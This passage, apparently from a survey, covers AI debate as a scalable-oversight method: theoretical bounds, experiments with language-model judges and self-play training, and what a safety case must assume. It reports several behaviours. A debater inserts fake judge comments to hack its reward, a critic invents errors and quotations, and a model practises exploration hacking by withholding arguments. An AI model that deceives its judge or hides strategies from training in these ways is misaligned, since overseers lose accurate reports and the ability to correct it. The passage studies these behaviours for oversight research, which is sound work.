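The bound depends on three conditions. The questions at the end of the argument must all be different, since one judgment would otherwise settle several of them. The bound also applies only to the argument Alice presents, and she might have a more stable one for the same conclusion. Finally, it treats human judgment as a black box that reveals only the answer to the question asked. If Bob knows that 20 papers used the same faulty data set, he can go straight to one of them, but the proof doesn't allow him to use knowledge of how the judgments are related.

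Rewriting the computation as arithmetic would avoid this limit, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers that implausible for human judgment. The paper leaves open whether a weaker form of access would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

Chen and colleagues assume instead that the answers follow a low-degree polynomial and that the model has limited computing power. One query is then enough. In the simplest case, the polynomial is a straight line. Two different lines cross at most once, so a model that claims a false line is wrong at almost every point, and a random check will probably expose it. Any database of yes-or-no entries can take this form if one adds suitable values between the entries. With human judgment, however, the judge would have to supply these values, and nobody can say what a person would think at a point between two questions.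 Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards answers that a simple machine learning model could learn.

### Which arguments are stable enough

Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence and leave a margin for error are best suited to rules that make fragile arguments lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention empirical science and legal arguments. In their drug example, two thirds of the studies support the drug, so a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority. They consider it reasonable to distrust an argument that relies on imprecise human judgments but fails if one of them is slightly off.

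Mathematical proofs are the clearest counterexample, but legal documents can be just as fragile. In an example from Chen and colleagues, every passage of a long contract has to be correct, so a contract with 200 passages has a sensitivity of 200.

Taking the majority answer of several people, as Chen and colleagues suggest, protects against individual mistakes but doesn't make a proof stable. If ten people check each of 1,000 steps and all approve, there are 10,000 answers. Changing just five of them, or 0.05%, can leave one step without a majority, and the conclusion then fails.

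Software may be in between. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should provide enough tests for the code to look reliable, even if Bob doubts any one test. Those tests would support the claim that the code usually works. The claim that it has no security hole is more fragile, because a single untested case can make it false.

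Arguments also need to be short. With a sensitivity of 4, the first catch is expected after about 1,000 debates for five splits, but after about a million for ten. Even if all 99 papers support a claim and only a majority is needed, the sensitivity is still about 2. A proof split into two halves that must both be right also has a sensitivity of 2, but with only two parts, sampling saves nothing over checking both. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, said that stability and compactness trade off. She said the important question is how quickly exploring the argument shows which debater is dishonest.

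Barnes called the work on prover-estimator debate impressive but didn't think it solved her original examples, or that it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also cited Christiano's example of a system that learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated texts, where this seems difficult. The system may be right about a word because of countless weak patterns that it can't turn into a short argument.

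Brown-Cohen and Irving proved, using the original definition of stability, that a stable argument exists whenever the smallest claims have enough independent evidence. The judge then has to know whether the evidence is independent. FBS debate allows errors to occur together, but it still needs the agreed rule to be correct. If 66 papers rely on one survey, a majority vote among them may be a poor guide to the truth even if Bob's sampling works perfectly.

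Nobody has measured how often people or AI systems can find stable arguments for what they know. In the discussion of the post, Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, proposed a test in which debaters who can see a textbook's proof argue, before a judge who can't, about whether the textbook uses one theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural for a textbook. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like. How often debaters can find stable arguments matters to any developer who wants to rely on debate, because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes stability as part of its case that a system is safe.

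Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the relevant problems fall into two groups. Debaters could prove precise mathematical claims in a language such as Lean, where a program checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. OpenAI's physics arguments don't fit easily into either group, because they were in ordinary language and a single wrong step could change the answer.

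## Experiments with language models and training by self-play

Proofs about debate mostly assume that the debaters play well and that the judge follows a known rule, but language models may do neither. Some experiments keep the models fixed and change the debate rules to see how the judge responds. Others train the debaters to win, as Irving and colleagues proposed.

### Debates between fixed models

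Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes the usual set-up. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read. Each debater defends one of two answers and can show the judge verified quotations. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is right half the time.

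*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews early results, which were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) got positive results with language models when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Kenton and colleagues (2024) got more mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage. These studies differ in their debaters, their judges and what the judges could see, as well as in the number of turns, so comparing them doesn't show how the number of turns affected the results.

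*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compared debates of two and four turns, with debaters speaking either one after the other or simultaneously and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. All four versions scored between 1.37 and 1.42 on one of the benchmark's measures, compared with 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. The number of turns had no effect on the "agent score difference", a measure of how much a protocol favours truth-telling over deception. These experiments were preliminary, and the paper recommends repeating them with more questions and more complex data sets. If a judge can settle a question after two turns, a test on that question can't show how useful two more turns would be.

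Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, let the judge decide when to stop. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. Statements could have up to 500 characters, and after each round the judge could vote or ask for another, up to five rounds in total. It nearly always asked for another, so letting a judge like this stop early would hardly shorten the debate. Its probabilities for the two answers differed clearly only in the fifth round, when it was reminded that no rounds were left.

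Results also depend on how capable the judge is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the proposed answer, on problems that the judge can also see. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a report on the same research, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write that debate beat consultancy only if the judge was above a certain level of ability, as when Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates by Opus 4.6. According to Kenton and colleagues, the research also showed that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. So debate helps only if the critic knows something that the judge doesn't and the judge can follow it.

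*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044) but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068). Neither p-value is strong evidence. A fall like this could happen even if debate did not favour wrong answers. If there are two possible answers and a judge who is right 85% of the time changes 9% of its verdicts at random, its accuracy falls to about 79%, because most of the verdicts it changes were right. The paper argues that researchers should account for what judges believed before the debate, but these figures do not.

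### Accuracy and win rates

For training, the judge's accuracy matters less than whether right answers win more often than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of an agent's solutions are right, and compare two judges:

| | Accepts a right solution | Accepts a wrong solution | Judge's accuracy | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh judge | 20% | 5% | 42.5% | 15 points |
| Lenient judge | 95% | 90% | 69.5% | 5 points |

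The harsh judge is wrong more often than not, but rewards right solutions three times as strongly.

The research group Arcadia Alignment measured the accuracy of the solutions in its 2026 experiments, using a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read the debate about each solution and estimated the probability that the solution was right. Each question took about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet and cost about $500.

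The researchers could then make any player stronger by choosing its best statements more often. Suppose a player draws n statements at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the one with the best score. The probability that it keeps the statement ranked r, counting from the worst, is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With a pool of 50 solutions, the best one comes up 2% of the time with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with 20. More draws likewise make the critic more likely to find the critiques that lower a solution's score most. The proposer takes this into account when it ranks its solutions, which makes the process backward induction on a sample of the game tree.

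On programming problems, choosing solutions that the judge rated higher raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, and a rebuttal also helped. On formal proofs in Lean, the critic helped, but the rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. This may be because the rebuttal gives the proposer the last word.

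Debates also give the judge more text. To control for this, the researchers gave a proposer without a critic extra reasoning tokens, as many as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but not on the proofs.

Making the critic stronger had no measurable effect overall, though it helped on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critics were better at finding numerical counterexamples. But the judge did little checking in one of the published examples. The solution uses a formula for the average number of random moves a walker needs to visit every point of a network. One critic tests it on a centre with two neighbours, starting the walker at the centre. The formula gives 6 and the critic calculates 4, but the correct average is 5. The judge gives the solution no chance of being right, without catching the critic's error.

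Both the formula and the critic are wrong. The correct number is 5, because the walker needs one move to reach the first neighbour, one to return and three more on average to reach the other. A second critic also calculated 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The judge had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, and it apparently accepted both calculations.

Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiments, and chose them because Sonnet 4.6 answered them correctly at most 60% of the time. The debaters also couldn't reason privately, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one.

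### Why training may not settle down

In self-play, each player's best strategy changes as the other learns. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that this could cause in debate. The agents learn to be honest, then forget how to refute lies because nobody lies any more, which makes lying effective again.

A simple model shows why this can happen even if honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose an honest answer scores 0, while a lie scores −1 if Bob refutes it and 1 if he doesn't. If he refutes lies with probability r, a lie scores 1 − 2r on average, so Alice does better to be honest as long as r is above one half. If she lies in a share q of debates, Bob's average score is

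q(2r − 1)

An increase of 0.01 in r therefore raises Bob's score by 0.02q. The gain is 0.01 when Alice lies in half of all debates, but 0.00002 when she lies in one debate out of 1,000. Once she stops lying, Bob's score no longer depends on r, so r can drift below one half as training changes the model in other ways. The designer could keep q above zero by making Bob practise against older, less honest copies of Alice.

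Players can also go round in circles without forgetting anything. In the simultaneous version of the vacation debate, Alice raises one of two objections to Bali while Bob prepares an answer to one of them. Let her raise the passport with probability ½ + x, and let him prepare for it with probability ½ + y. Alice wins if he prepares for the wrong objection, which has probability

(½ + x)(½ − y) + (½ − x)(½ + y) = ½ − 2xy

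In equilibrium, x and y are both zero. Gradient training changes each player's strategy a little in whichever direction improves its payoff. With a step size of s, Alice changes x by −2sy and Bob changes y by 2sx. Their squared distance from equilibrium is then

(x − 2sy)² + (y + 2sx)² = (1 + 4s²)(x² + y²)

Each step moves Alice and Bob further from equilibrium. With a step size of s = 0.1, a distance of 0.05 grows to about 0.36 after 100 steps. If Bob prepares for the passport too often, Alice switches to the hotel strike. Bob then prepares for the strike, and Alice switches back to the passport.

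The players' average strategies can still approach equilibrium, and the theorems of Chen and colleagues on large games give conditions for this. The theorems use external regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action throughout against the same opponent. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round falls towards zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

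A debate has too many possible statements to try each one. If a statement has 1,000 binary digits, the number of possible statements, N, is about 10³⁰¹. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that each player has a procedure that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. They cite a proof that exact best responses aren't enough, because the regret of any efficient method can still be of order √N, or about 10¹⁵⁰ here. But if the procedure adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, the regret after T rounds is only of order √(T ln N). The noise makes the player harder to predict and therefore harder to exploit. Ignoring constant factors, regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds.

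They also give a method that limits internal regret, which is what a player could have gained by replacing one particular statement with another every time they made it. This is useful in games that aren't zero-sum, but debate is zero-sum, so limiting external regret is enough.

To apply the theorem, a developer would need a language model that finds nearly best responses. Developers also normally deploy one version of a model, whereas the guarantee is for the average strategy across versions. To play that strategy, they would have to keep the earlier versions and pick one at random for each debate.

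In their experiment with QuALITY, Chen and colleagues tried adding noise to the judge's feedback, making the debaters' choice of words more random, and doing both. All three changes increased the share of correct verdicts, but only the increase from the combination was statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). A standard correction for three comparisons would require p below 0.017. They also didn't train any models, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

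### Training debaters to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters made judges more accurate on QuALITY questions with two possible answers. According to the paper, earlier attempts hadn't significantly improved accuracy. The researchers used a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the better of two responses. They assigned the sides, and each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The experiment therefore shows that judges can learn more from debaters who are better at winning, but it doesn't show that such debaters would choose the right answer.

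Kenton and colleagues train one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice and Bob. Alice solves a maths problem, choosing her own answer, and Bob writes a critique of her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether her final answer is right. This judge stays fixed during training. It votes eight times, and each player's reward is their share of the votes, so if six are for Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers use the right answers only to measure the results.

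In the comparison without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, she didn't develop this behaviour, and her accuracy stayed near its peak:

| What Alice's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
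|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| The right answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the right answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-only peak. They admit that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The table also combines four debate runs and three judge-only runs, but includes only one run with the right answers.

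The researchers consider the lack of a collapse in accuracy more important, because developers without the right answers can't tell when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to Alice's solutions. Alice therefore had less opportunity to learn how to exploit the judge, which may explain part of the difference.

### Word limits, order and extra turns

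Debate worked in this experiment only with a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her right and wrong solutions get the same reward, so she gets no training signal.

Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, penalizing each excess word, and found similar peak accuracy with all three. The limit had a larger effect on which debater won than on accuracy. At 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. The researchers acknowledge that these limits prevent Bob from fully explaining subtle errors, but they expect debaters to exploit the judge if nothing restricts them.

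Judges can also favour an argument because of where it appears in the text. When one agent proposes a solution and the other criticises it, the designer can't correct for this by swapping the order, because the critique has to follow the solution. Any advantage from speaking last is then included in the critic's score.

Giving Alice an extra turn to reply to the critique did not help with the usual judge. It did help when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Alice's accuracy then came close to what she had achieved with the stronger judge and no reply. But the debate became worse, with Bob inventing quotations and Alice responding with capital letters and accusations.

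Debate training didn't teach Bob to be honest. In one version, he was told to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and he behaved the same way as a Bob told to make the strongest case against Alice. Instructions to Alice to give wrong answers also lost their effect, since she could win more easily by solving the problem. But when Bob was told to mislead a weak judge, he kept inventing errors despite training.

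If developers only want to use Alice's answers, it may not matter that a critic learns to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a smaller model in which solutions became more accurate even though the critic learned to do this. But the judge's verdicts then become a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

The two groups disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic did about as well as an optimised one, while Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with a fixed critic, and others that allowed draws, did no better than the judge alone. The different methods may explain the disagreement about critics. Arcadia Alignment chose the best of 20 solutions to one problem, and Alice can't learn a trick that works on every problem this way, a limitation the group mentions. She can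 learn such a trick through long training, and a fixed critic can't learn to expose it.

Bob learned to tell whether Alice's solutions were correct when he was trained with the right answers. He improved only slowly when his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict, either of which would limit how much a better critic could help.

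The researchers also looked for cycles, because the win rate can stay steady while both players are still changing at the same pace. They played each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, up to 5% of the training steps away, and did the same for Bob. Alice kept improving against a given Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob kept improving against a given Alice until about 25%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. This is encouraging, but comparing nearby versions would probably miss a slow cycle in which Bob gradually loses the ability to counter a strategy that Alice stopped using long ago.

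### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, which is designed to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. They used the QuALITY dataset and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The prover and the estimator started as copies of the same model but trained separately. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, rather than people, judged the claims at the end of each debate by majority vote over several checks.

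After each batch of debates, the estimator adjusted its probabilities to reduce their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover's reward depended on finding sub-claims where the estimator was wrong and on reaching the right final answer. The prover updated only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a run of 100.

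Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned anything. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The KL divergence, which measures how far the prover's outputs had moved from the original model's, stayed almost flat. The larger models gave similar results, with a prover reward near zero, although the largest trained for four days. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability of about 50%.

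Guan and Hou's measurements don't support their conclusion that the agents converge to degenerate strategies and that the failure is structural rather than a result of scale. The prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator, and the experiment didn't test what a strong prover would do under these rules. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol, and list small models, short debates and limited computing power among the limitations.

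The rewards also differed from the theory. The estimator was trained to give accurate probabilities instead of receiving the negative of the prover's payoff, so the game wasn't zero-sum. The paper describes comparisons with direct answers and with ordinary debate but reports no results for either. All this suggests that optimisation failed, and it leaves open whether the protocol works. Guan and Hou propose making the final verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator alone, and then training both players together.

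### What a safety case has to assume

A developer who relies on debate has to argue that training has reached something close to an equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what this would take for a system that does AI research inside a company. In an approximate global equilibrium, neither debater could gain more than a small amount on average by changing its policy, which covers everything it would say in any debate. A local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes to the models. The argument needs three claims:

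1. Two models with realistic computing power can be in an approximate global equilibrium.
2. Training has reached a local equilibrium.
3. This local equilibrium is an approximate global one.

The first claim requires a proof. For prover-estimator debate, the sketch requires that the estimator need at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover. The sketch's proposed evidence for the second claim is that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. Since a steady win rate isn't enough in self-play, developers would also have to compare models from different stages of training.

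The third claim has the least support. According to the sketch, fast algorithms exist for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for them. Ordinary training might settle on a poor local equilibrium or take far too long to find a good one.

The sketch tentatively identifies the main obstacle as exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. One suggested test is to keep Alice fixed, train Bob further and see whether her reward falls. The cycle that Irving and colleagues describe is a reason to also keep Bob fixed and train a new Alice. If the current Alice is honest and Bob has forgotten how to refute lies, only training a new Alice to lie to him would reveal the problem. According to the sketch,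 nobody yet knows how to guarantee that models have explored enough.

The developer also has to decide how close to equilibrium the models must be. In the earlier example of FBS debate, lying can lower Alice's average score by as little as 0.002. If Bob can't predict which claims are false, the models could be within 0.002 of equilibrium while Alice lies in every debate.
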